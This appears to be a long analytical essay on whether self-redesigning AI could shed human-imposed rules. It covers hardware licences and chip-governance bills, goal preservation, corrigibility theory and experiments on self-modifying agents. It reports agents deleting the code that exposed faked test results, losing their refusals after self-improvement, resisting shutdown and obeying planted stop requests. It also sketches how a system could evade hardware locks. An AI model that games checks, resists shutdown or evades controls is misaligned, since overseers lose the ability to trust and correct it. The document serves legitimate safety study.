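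Tampering is the more obvious worry. If a flexHEG enclosure detected interference, it would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. Its designers want it to resist state-level attackers but expect early versions to compromise on security. A system confined to computers would need a person or a robot to open the enclosure. But no test can show that the enclosure will withstand an attacker more capable than anyone who has tried to break it.

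It may be easier for the system to persuade people to renew the licence than to break the hardware lock. Singularity Weblog's *A Reader’s Response to “Hard-Wired AI”*, a reply to Faggella's article, claims that teaching a flea to run Apple would be more plausible than people controlling a superintelligence. That comparison is weak against hardware, because a lock can work without being more intelligent than the system it restricts. It applies better to the people who hold the keys. They would have to decide every few months whether to stop a profitable system that they might not understand, and renewal could easily become routine.

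De Garis raised another problem when a correspondent suggested putting a bomb inside every intelligent machine. He replied that a machine with nearly human intelligence would know that people could destroy it and would regard them as very threatening. A licence might likewise lead a system that wanted to keep running to see people as a threat, and give it a reason to look for chips that did not need one.

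### Who holds the keys and the factory

A flexHEG's rules could be controlled by the chip's owner, a government or a group of governments. Whoever controls them could easily gain great power over the chips' users. Petrie and colleagues propose reducing this danger by requiring several major states to sign any change to the rules. This would also prevent any one state from releasing its existing chips from the rules. But a state that could make its own chips could still avoid the rules by producing chips without flexHEGs. To prevent this, the states would probably have to monitor every relevant chip factory and register all powerful AI chips.

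Del Monte also recognised that some countries might refuse to use his circuits, and he wanted treaties backed by the threat of retaliation. Petrie and colleagues rely more on self-interest. In a simple model, they find that an agreement would be stable under three conditions. Other countries must detect cheating quickly enough that the cheater has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race. The countries must also believe that uncoordinated development carries at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and they must value winning at less than 1.5 times the present balance of power.

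As a rough calculation, suppose the present balance is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. A country that cheats with a 75 per cent chance of winning and a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that values victory at 1.5, can expect 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is almost exactly what it already has. If a well-hidden factory raised the chance of winning to 90 per cent, the result would be about 1.2, and the country would gain by cheating. This calculation applies to states, which have something to lose if an agreement collapses, but a superintelligence with its own factory might have nothing to lose.

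Some parts of this could arrive before a full flexHEG. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends developing licences separately, along with "fixed sets", which limit which other chips a chip can work with. US lawmakers have so far asked for much less. The Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips to verify their location, to make them harder to smuggle into China. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, soon after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By November the bill was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), but Congress had not settled the final text.

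The location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted landmark. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough answer proves that the chip is nearby. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that smugglers could reroute or disable such signals and that most of the burden would fall on honest companies. Rerouting slows the answer, so it should not make a distant chip appear close unless someone has copied the chip's secret identity key. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that the method has already been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 chips. That makes it the most mature of these mechanisms, but it verifies only a chip's location.

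The bill does not require an off-switch. Nvidia had campaigned against "kill switches" in its chips, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the bill explicitly forbids them. But the clause it quotes says only that the bill must not be read as requiring kill switches or other mechanisms that might hinder a chip, which would leave manufacturers free to add one. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

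The MATCH Act, in the same defence bill, would more directly affect who controls chip factories by compelling American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. If it worked, fewer countries could make advanced chips outside an agreement. But restrictions can also encourage people to build alternatives, as a former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He fears the same result with chips, and says that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

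He opposes the bills, and Huawei's sales could have grown for other reasons. The satellites are better evidence, because manufacturers advertised that theirs had no regulated parts. A compulsory off-switch under foreign control would give customers a much stronger reason to buy elsewhere than paperwork did. A hardware rule could therefore help create factories whose chips don't comply with it.

### Rules a system cannot remove and rules it wants to keep

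Licences and filters are meant to constrain a system whether or not it agrees. In August 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed relying instead on what the system wants, and urged companies to give AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). He argued that a mother with her baby is the only working example of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He also warned that "if it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me", according to a commentary published on illuminem.

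A lock on the old chip does not constrain a new chip that the system designs. But a system that wanted to protect people, as most mothers want to protect babies they could abandon, would have a reason to pass that wish to every successor, including those that no person ever inspected. This assumes that the wish would survive the redesign and that somebody knows how to create it in the first place.

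Even if Hinton's proposal worked, it would align the system without giving people control over it. A baby can get its mother's attention by crying, but it cannot stop her from having it vaccinated. People in the baby's position might be safe and well cared for but still unable to stop the system or change its plans.

LeCun replied that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of objective-driven AI, and he too compares his guardrails to instincts. His design tries to combine the two kinds of rule. People would fix the system's objectives and guardrails in its architecture, and it would have no other aims, so it could not remove the rules and would not want to. Animal instincts are a mixed precedent. Hunger is about as hardwired as a drive can be, but people who want to be thin take drugs to suppress it.

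Fixing the objectives permanently would also prevent the people who chose them from correcting mistakes without replacing the hardware. If the designers used a poor measure of empathy, such as how often people smile, the system would keep pursuing it. Human control includes the power to correct a system, so a rule that nobody can change reduces that control. Petrie and colleagues avoid this by making their rules updatable. But those rules are secure only if the keys for updating them are, because a system that obtained the keys could change the rules itself.

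A hardware lock also makes it harder to learn a system's goals. While the lock holds, a system that aims to follow the safety rule may behave exactly like one that merely cannot break it. The difference might first appear in the chip the system designs to replace its own.

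## Would a machine that can rewrite itself keep the goals it was given?

A hardwired rule does not move with a system to a new chip, but the system's goals might. Steve Omohundro, co-author of *Provably Safe Systems*, gave the classic reason to expect this. An agent chooses actions according to how well they serve its current goal. A machine whose goal is to cure malaria would expect fewer cures from a successor whose only goal is to win at chess, however capable that successor was. The machine therefore has a reason to build a successor that shares its goal.

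In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) used "drives" to mean tendencies that will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Goal preservation is one of these drives, so by this definition it is a default that designers can change.

The argument assumes that the machine has a clear goal to preserve. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), Omohundro said that realistic systems will have conflicting goals, like a program that has to choose between playing chess and playing checkers. He expected a self-improving system to settle these conflicts with a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. But settling a conflict can change what the system does. If developers had trained a system to be both helpful and honest without deciding which mattered more, the system would have to decide, and its successors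 might preserve a decision that no person had made.

### Three ways to score the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) stated Omohundro's argument mathematically and looked for cases where it fails. They imagined an agent that can rewrite any part of its goals or decision-making at any time. They deliberately gave it more freedom than any real system has, because if even this agent leaves its goals alone, an agent with fewer opportunities to change them will too.

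The agent picks the action with the highest expected score. Its designers have to decide whether it scores the future by its present goal or by the goal it will have by then, and whether it takes into account that a rewritten agent will behave differently.

Suppose an agent can earn 10 points tomorrow by doing its task and, for simplicity, only tomorrow's points count. Today it could rewrite its goal so that doing nothing tomorrow scores 100.

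If an agent gets 10 points for doing a task but could rewrite its goal to get 100 for doing nothing, its choice depends on how it evaluates the change. A hedonistic agent judges future outcomes by the goal it will have then, so it rewrites its goal to get 100 instead of 10. An ignorant agent uses its present goal but assumes that rewriting the goal won't change its behavior. It expects to do the task and get 10 either way, so it has no preference and might rewrite its goal by accident. A realistic agent also uses its present goal, but it predicts that it would do nothing after the rewrite. That is worth 0 by its present goal, so it leaves the goal alone.

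| Agent | Score it expects if it keeps its goal | Score it expects if it rewrites its goal | What it does | Actual result by the original goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 100 | Rewrites | 0 |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Either | 10 or 0 |
| Realistic | 10 | 0 | Keeps its goal | 10 |

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out choosing the best actions for its original goal, every later version of it will too. The agent can still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but it will never choose a rewrite that it expects to serve the original goal less well. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that one of the agent's best strategies leaves the goal alone. The newer theorem covers all of the best strategies, so it holds however the agent chooses between them.

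The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite will do, but a system redesigning its own chips would often have to guess. Suppose a new chip would double the agent's score from 10 to 20 but might corrupt its goal, which would reduce the score to 0. If the probability of corruption is *p*, the expected score with the new chip is 20 × (1 − *p*), which is more than 10 whenever *p* is below one half. A realistic agent would therefore accept a 49 per cent chance of losing its goal. If the corrupted successor would do enough damage to score −100 instead of 0, the agent would still accept a risk of up to about 8 per cent. An agent that cared about people could take this risk for their benefit, even though they might never have agreed to it.

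### Would it satisfy itself and stop?

Telmo Menezes (2016) thinks that every superintelligence people design will end up like the hedonistic agent. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* gives the example of a program that solves a sliding-block puzzle. A solved puzzle scores 100 minus the number of moves, and the quickest solution takes two moves, so the best possible score is 98. If the program learns to alter the scoring, it can give itself a score of infinity without moving a block, and it then has no reason to do anything more.

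Designers could try to protect the scoring, but Menezes argues that a superintelligence, by definition, could defeat any protection people devised. He concludes that a designed superintelligence would eventually become inert, while one that evolved in competition with others would stay active, because evolution eliminates anything that stops trying to persist. He also argues that protecting a designed machine's goal makes it more dangerous, because the machine stays active longer and has more time to start an evolutionary process.

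This argument shows at most that the machine could change its goal, not that it would want to. Only a hedonistic agent would compare infinity with 98 as if the two scores came from the same scoring system. A realistic agent would judge the change by how many puzzles it would help solve, and it wouldn't help solve any.

It would also be unsafe to rely on a hedonistic machine to stop. Everitt and colleagues point out that it might care only about surviving to keep enjoying its perfect score, and that it could be hard to stop. Being switched off or having its old goal restored would threaten that score.

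Realistic agents can cheat too. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that would not rewrite its goal but might tamper with the program that reports who won. Their theorem does not rule this out, because it covers changes to the goal but not to the evidence the agent receives. They also warn that many AI systems use reinforcement learning, which can create the hedonistic incentive. Only experiments can establish which of the three agents a trained system most resembles.

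### Proving that a successor is safe

A realistic agent has to predict what its successor will do. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest way to do this. His Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected future score. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, groups Gödel machines with other methods that search through possible programs for a provable improvement. In theory the search finds a better program if one exists, but in practice it takes far too much computation.

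Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described another difficulty in 2013, one that faster computers would not remove. Suppose a machine plans a successor that will act only after proving that the action is safe. The successor will be more capable and will find proofs that the machine has never thought of, so the machine cannot check the successor's decisions in advance. It needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe.

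Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents the machine from proving this guarantee if both use the same logical system. The theorem applies to any system strong enough to prove basic facts about its own proofs. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P.

Let P be the statement that a new cooling system is safe. If the machine can prove that a proof of P would be reliable, then by Löb's theorem it can already prove P. It can therefore vouch for the successor's conclusions only where it could have reached them itself. It also can't vouch for every proof, because that would include any proof that 0 = 1. By the same theorem, it could then prove that 0 = 1, which would make its logic worthless.

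A machine can often prove that its successor is reliable if the successor uses a weaker logic. But if every generation builds a weaker successor, each can prove less than the one before, which is the opposite of what recursive self-improvement requires. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of reasoning power.

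Researchers have since tried to change the logic or do without proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) reports that most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use logics that become inconsistent when an agent reasons about itself, and offers two logics that avoid the problem. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so a machine might be able to have high confidence in its successor without proof.

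Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, took up Armstrong's idea. They say a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it, so that it repeats from one version to the next like tiles on a floor. They proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that maximises its expected score never gains by modifying itself. The agent needs to know how its later self will make decisions, but not what those decisions will be. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked for this, since nobody can predict every move of a more intelligent successor.

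The assumptions are strong, and Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches. In their most realistic theorem, each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must also know how good its next decision will be before making it, which they compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before choosing it.

The theorem also assumes that an agent's success depends only on what it does, not on other facts such as which processor it runs on. But a system would redesign its hardware because a better processor would let it do more. The theorem shows that an agent can be content to stay as it is, but a self-improving machine needs to know which changes it can trust.

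The Löb obstacle matters to anyone who wants a guarantee that lasts through a long series of successors, since nobody has yet found one that works for a realistic machine. It does not imply that a machine will lose its goals or refuse to improve itself. People replace machines all the time without proving that the new ones are safe, and an AI system could do the same.

### Must some of the code stay the same?

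*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. It could improve the parts that think but not change the parts that act. The successor would then only give advice, and letting it do that is easier to justify than letting it act on its own conclusions.

Yampolskiy asks whether a self-improving system needs some code that never changes, such as its goals and the module that verifies each new version. He compares this code to stretches of DNA that are the same across many related species. Every rewrite would need a new proof of safety, but he suspects that proving a slightly changed program safe would be easier than writing a proof from scratch, which would be a reason to keep each change as small as possible.

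Yampolskiy also gives a reason to doubt that the code would stay the same. He expects a system that becomes more rational to remove its biases, and it might treat the constraints people programmed into it as biases too.

Even code that never changes could behave differently on new hardware. A chip with a different set of instructions can run an old program only after somebody translates it, and a chip that rounds numbers differently could change a close decision. Demski and colleagues say that the details of the hardware don't matter as long as it runs the software faithfully. When a system designs its own chips, somebody has to check that the chips run its software faithfully.

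A machine can also leave its goal code unchanged but alter other parts that the code depends on, just as LeCun's fixed guardrails would depend on a learned ability to recognise people. A realistic agent would try to avoid this mistake, but it could do so only if it noticed the problem.

### A mistaken goal is just as hard to change

De Garis feared that a machine experimenting on itself would accidentally lose its concern for people. A realistic agent would try to prevent that, but it would protect a mistaken goal just as carefully.

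Suppose the designers of the agent in the example discover that they gave it the wrong task. They want to correct its goal so that tomorrow it does the right task, which is worth only 2 points by its present goal. The realistic agent has a reason to resist, because keeping its present goal would earn it 10. It rejected the 100-point rewrite for the same reason, since that would also have lowered its score by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent with a badly specified goal will resist its designers' attempts to change it.

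*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives three reasons why people might need to change an AI system's goal. They may have specified the wrong one. For example, training a model to win users' approval can make it flatter them. They may have specified the right goal but failed to teach it properly. Or they may change their minds, perhaps because of something they learned from the AI itself. Better engineering could reduce the first two problems, but people would still change their minds.

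Designers could try to avoid the problem by building a system that keeps learning what people want. But Everitt and colleagues note that if this learning would change its goal, a realistic agent will want to stop learning, because a later version with a different goal would do worse by the current one. The agent might also stop exploring unfamiliar options, because experiments usually lower its score.

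People can correct a system's goal as often as they like while it cannot resist. Once it can defend itself, or design a successor that nobody else can alter, the goal it has at that time may become permanent. A system's tendency to keep its goal therefore helps people only if they get the goal right before then.

### Building a system that accepts correction

Corrigibility is the proposed remedy. Nate Soares and three colleagues introduced the term in 2015, and Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their five conditions:

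1. The agent shuts down when people press the button.
2. It does not stop people from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or cause anyone to press it.
4. Any successors or helpers that it builds also respect shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

These conditions are difficult to meet together. Hudson imagines a robot that has to cross a square where it may receive a request to shut down. A button elsewhere disables these requests. If designers punish the robot for refusing a request, it detours to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it waits in the square until a request arrives. They could punish it for pressing the button, but a capable system might prevent requests in ways they had not thought of.

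"The Off-Switch Game", a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a system that wants whatever a person wants but is unsure what that is. The system can carry out a plan immediately, or wait and let the person switch it off. If the person switches it off, the system learns that the plan was probably bad, so it has a reason to leave the switch alone.

Suppose a good plan is worth 10, a bad plan is worth −10 and switching off is worth 0. If the system is 60 per cent sure that its plan is good, acting immediately is worth 6 − 4, or 2. Waiting for a person to judge the plan is worth 5 if that person is right 90 per cent of the time, because they will stop most of the bad plans, so the system should wait.

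Now suppose the system is 95 per cent sure. Acting is worth 9 and waiting 8.5, because the person is more likely to stop a good plan by mistake than to catch a bad one. With these payoffs, the system acts without permission whenever it is more confident in its plan than in the person's judgement. A superintelligence might have good grounds for that confidence most of the time.

Hudson points out two other limits of the game. The system must already be trying to do what people want, which is itself an unsolved problem. Later work also found that when the person and the system each know things the other does not, the system may not accept being switched off.

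Nayebi deals with the confidence problem by ranking the system's aims. His system has separate scores for deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task, in that order. The scores are weighted so unequally that no success at the task can make up for failing to defer. He proves that in a single round of the off-switch game, this system always waits for the person, however sure it is of its plan. He also proves that no single reward can satisfy all five of Soares's conditions in every environment of a certain kind that includes the chance to rewire the reward.

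He separately proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, meaning that a system can accept every correction and still do harm, or resist correction and still do good. His own system is beneficial on average only if people watch it carefully enough to switch it off when it would do harm.

Hudson constructs a corrigible version of almost any goal. His method first lets the agent refuse a shutdown request without penalty, so it gains nothing by making a detour to the button. It then scores each action as if the agent were going to refuse, even if the agent accepts, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent considers only this immediate score, not future rewards.

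The table applies this to Hudson's robot, with illustrative numbers. Reaching the target is worth 10, the detour subtracts 1, the chance of a shutdown request is one half, and the bonus is 0.1.

| What the robot does | Score under the original goal | Score under the corrigible goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight there, refuses requests | 10 | 10 |
| Goes straight there, accepts requests | 5 | 10.1 |
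| Presses the button first, refuses requests | 9 | 9 |
| Presses the button first, accepts requests | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the new goal, the robot does best by going straight to the target and shutting down if asked, as the designers wanted. They did not have to list every way of blocking a request, because any method with a downside for the robot is now worse than going straight there. The robot has no reason to avoid a method without a downside, so Hudson says that designers must make sure disrupting the channel has at least a slight one.

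The weak point of this method is that it gives the agent the ability to refuse correction and relies on the new goal to keep it from doing so. If training produced a goal that only roughly matched the intended one, the agent could refuse a correction without having to bypass any safeguard.

### Would corrigibility be passed on?

An agent could obey its own off-switch and still build a successor that did not. Hudson's basic version does not rule this out, because it scores each action by what it would achieve for the original goal, and a successor that kept working after a shutdown command would often achieve more than one that stopped.

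Hudson therefore defines a stronger property, recursive corrigibility. A goal has this property if it is corrigible and every agent it motivates its holder to create also has a recursively corrigible goal. He describes a change to his method that is meant to pass corrigibility on to new agents. His definition assumes a known set of actions that create agents without the property. Those actions might be identifiable when a system copies its own program, but they would be much harder to identify when it improves only one circuit of a new chip.

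Nayebi extends his guarantee to agents that create other agents over many steps. He allows for small errors in what the system has learned and how it plans, and proves that the probability of breaking any safety condition stays below a limit that depends on those errors. This is more realistic than promising certainty, but the errors have to stay small. If each generation independently had a 99 per cent chance of passing on corrigibility, the chance of it lasting ten generations would be about 90 per cent, and for a hundred generations it would be about 37 per cent.

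Testing every successor would help, but Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent that somebody has tampered with will ever stop being corrigible. A procedure can do so for a fixed number of steps, so inspectors could in principle certify a system for a limited period and then recheck it.

A realistic agent builds successors that serve its present goal. It therefore has a reason to make them corrigible if that goal includes people being able to correct future systems, but not if the goal only rewards the agent for its own obedience.

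### Staying able to learn

A system could be willing to accept correction but no longer able to accept it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, therefore propose that a self-modifying system must remain "teachable", meaning that after any series of changes it is allowed to make, new information from people can still change what it believes and does.

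A system could become less responsive to human correction without any wish to resist people. For example, suppose a system learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and the corrections tend to lower its rewards. It might gradually give them less weight until they have almost no effect, even though it still receives every correction, runs its usual update, and behaves well on familiar tests. It might also simplify its picture of the world until it has no concept of consent or deception, and could then treat a correction about deception only as an isolated exception.

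Ordinary neural networks can similarly lose their ability to learn new things after long training. Wang and colleagues argue that self-modification makes this loss more dangerous, because a system could choose changes that cause it and repeat them.

One proposal is to make every self-modification pass two checks: it must not reduce the system's performance, and it must leave the system responsive to correction. People could test responsiveness by giving the system a fixed set of corrections and measuring whether its behaviour also changes in similar cases outside the set. They could also reserve part of the system's capacity for learning from corrections, so that ordinary training could not use it up.

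The evidence for the proposal is thin. Wang and colleagues trained one small classifier up to a set limit and another past it. Both were about 92 per cent accurate on familiar data. The same corrections then improved accuracy by 0.50 percentage points in the classifier that stopped at the limit and 0.44 in the one that continued. The stated ranges were roughly 0.4 and 0.3 points either way, so the difference could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues call the experiment a toy illustration.

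A system that recognised the test could also learn from the test corrections and ignore later ones. If the checks were part of the code it could rewrite, it could remove them. Wang and colleagues accept this and want the checks out of the system's reach, in protected hardware or an external approval process. With an external process, people could check any successor, on any hardware, as long as nobody could switch the successor on without their approval.

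## What have experiments with self-modifying systems shown?

Researchers have let AI agents rewrite their own code, memory and tools, then checked whether the agents' safeguards survived. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it act, for example by running commands or editing files. None of the agents was a superintelligence or altered its hardware, but these experiments come closest to testing the third premise, that machines that redesign themselves can shed the rules people gave them. In most of the experiments, some safeguards weakened even though nobody had tried to weaken them.

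### An agent that rewrites its own code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may change itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one agent that writes and repairs software. The agent reads the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The system then tests the new version on programming problems and stores any version that can still edit code. Later rounds can build on any stored version, even one that scored badly.

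After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On a second set of problems, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and started trying several solutions and picking the best. When the researchers had the original agent make all the changes, the gains soon tapered off. Some of the progress therefore came from agents getting better at improving agents, a small case of recursive self-improvement.

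However, the agents could not change the language model they ran on, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or the procedure that chose which versions to develop. They worked in an isolated environment with time limits, and the researchers found no harmful behaviour. Other systems, such as Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

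One of the agents did game a check for faked test results. The language model sometimes wrote out an imaginary test run and made up the results instead of running the tests, and the researchers asked the system to fix this. They had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. The agent that gamed the check earned a perfect score after only two changes because it had deleted the code that added the markers, against its instructions. Without markers to copy, the model could go on inventing results undetected. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without this trick.

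The researchers had hidden the scoring program from the agents, and they found more gaming when it was visible. But hiding it was not enough, because the program relied on markers that the agents' own code produced. Everitt and colleagues' chess player, which might tamper with the program that reports who won, has the same weakness. The agent that deleted the markers may not have been trying to cheat, since a comment in its new code describes the change as a switch to a more structured format, but the system would have rewarded the deletion whatever the reason.

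### Agents that go on learning

An agent can also change without editing its code, for example by keeping notes on past tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined changes to an agent's model weights, memory, tools, and workflow (the order in which it carries out the steps of a task).

In the memory experiment, a coding agent initially refused 99.4 per cent of requests for malicious code. It then worked on ordinary software repairs for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. With these summaries in its memory, it refused 54.4 per cent, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Optimising a different agent's workflow cut its refusal rate from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The new workflow generated three answers and combined them into one, sometimes favouring the most detailed answer, which for a malicious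 request was also the most harmful.

Some of these changes were gradual, but one was sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds and would have passed a safety test at round 50. It then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It learned to associate refunds with high ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

The remedies helped only partly. When the researchers told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusals recovered to 66.9 per cent. Extra safety training for a model that had trained itself raised its rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its rate before the self-training.

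The results on tools are weaker evidence about self-modification. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most careful model refused about 7 per cent of the time. This shows that agents miss hidden dangers, but the study had no earlier, safer version of the agents to compare them with.

Later studies found similar declines. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that models from three families refused 96 to 99 per cent of harmful requests at first, but only around 70 to 75 per cent after 500 steps of self-improvement. It predicts a further collapse over longer runs, but its data do not clearly support this, because the steepest losses came in the first 200 steps and the rates had stabilised by the end. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), which followed agents for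 up to 800 steps, found a decline even when all the experience they learned from was harmless. It traces the decline mainly to experience of carrying out tasks. One plausible explanation is that learning from completed tasks makes an agent more inclined to complete tasks, including those it should refuse.

Most of this evidence concerns text and code, but *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) found one case of an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The agent completed unsafe tasks 55.3 per cent of the time after training itself, up from 39.5 per cent before.

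Measuring the damage fairly requires giving the same tests to an agent that has not changed. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using personal assistants that could read a fictional user's emails, health records and finances. It paired assistants that could rewrite their operating instructions, memory procedures or tools with copies that could not. One of the self-modifying assistants rewrote a tool so that hiding private details became optional instead of the default.

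The assistants that had changed themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests. The unchanged copies failed none, largely because the researchers had searched for tests that only the changed assistants would fail. Across all 3,435 versions of the tests tried in the search, the changed assistants failed 32 per cent and the unchanged ones 24 per cent. This gap of 8 percentage points is a better guide to the effect of the self-changes, but a search for failures can't show how often the assistants would fail in ordinary use. The self-changes also improved task performance. In the selected runs, the changed assistants completed 47.2 per cent of the tasks, compared with 35.7 per cent for the unchanged copies.

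### When people find the fault and it stays

An unsafe change can persist after it has been detected. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that must check a user's permission before every protected action. AI editors repeatedly rewrote the programs to make them run more efficiently. One typical shortcut, which passed every test, was to remember that a user had permission and check again only when the user's digital pass changed.

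The researchers then changed the rules so that someone higher up could withdraw permission without altering the pass. Programs with the shortcut kept acting on permission that had been withdrawn. In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept choosing the unsafe program, even though its archive held a correct one each time, because it still ranked programs by their old scores. When the researchers refreshed the scores under the new rules, all 48 runs ended with a program that passed the original tests, but three of those programs were still unsafe on new combinations of events.

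A fault could also persist when the rules had not changed, because one version of the system left a faulty program running if all its proposed replacements failed the tests too. Going back to the original program, which was slower but correct, ended the failure every time. The original was also a better starting point for repairs. After six rounds of editing, 14 of 42 faulty programs were still unsafe when the editors worked on the faulty version, compared with one when they worked on the original. With full testing, the final programs were correct and still cost over 43 per cent less to run, excluding the tests.

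These results are encouraging, but the researchers supplied a correct first program and reliable tests, and the AI editors did not change themselves. If a system moved to new hardware, people might have no earlier version that would run on the new hardware.

Robots that learn from their own practice already raise a mild form of this problem. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a review of such robots, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) warn that a safeguard built for one version of a system may not work after an update. For example, engineers might set a limit on a robot arm's movements and test it with one controller. If an update rescales the numbers that the controller uses, the same limit may allow a different physical movement, even though it is still in place and nobody has tampered with it. Luo and colleagues therefore want engineers to record which version each safety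 check covered, and to treat the check as out of date when that version changes.

In one simulated experiment, a robot agent wrote and saved its own program for judging whether it had succeeded. The program was wrong about 91 per cent of the 699 attempts it declared successful. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6 per cent, while two similar runs without the program reached 15.5 and 23.6 per cent. Three runs are too few to tell how often this happens, but they show how an agent can mislead itself without trying to deceive people.

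Many of the review's recommendations come from reasoning about how self-modification could fail rather than from accidents. None of the physical studies it covers has yet isolated a gain from recursion, and it leaves out machines that redesign their own bodies. It does point out that engineers can restore old software in minutes but that doing so does not repair a broken gripper, a difference that would matter for hardware redesign.

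### Will an agent stop when told?

The experiments above mostly measured whether agents refused harmful requests or stayed within their permissions. Human control also requires that a system stop on command. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested this in thirteen leading models. The models worked through a list of maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down partway through. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems.

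Grok 4 resisted shutdown the most. It avoided shutdown 67 per cent of the time when the instructions made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the work. When the instructions added that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction", the figure fell to 2 per cent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance, and that the case for such resistance is weak where both the request and the reasons for it are clear.

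*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) ran a much larger test on newer models. It inserted a request to stop into recorded sessions of agents doing programming work, then asked a model to respond. Seven models faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests. Each model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its real operator. A model failed if it refused, postponed the shutdown or went on with the task.

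The models failed in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 1.4 per cent on recorded conversations with developers, and 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands. In a separate trial, the researchers removed the signature check. They also planted fake stop requests, which the agents were supposed to ignore, in files that the agents read while working. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results.

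| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Wrongly obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

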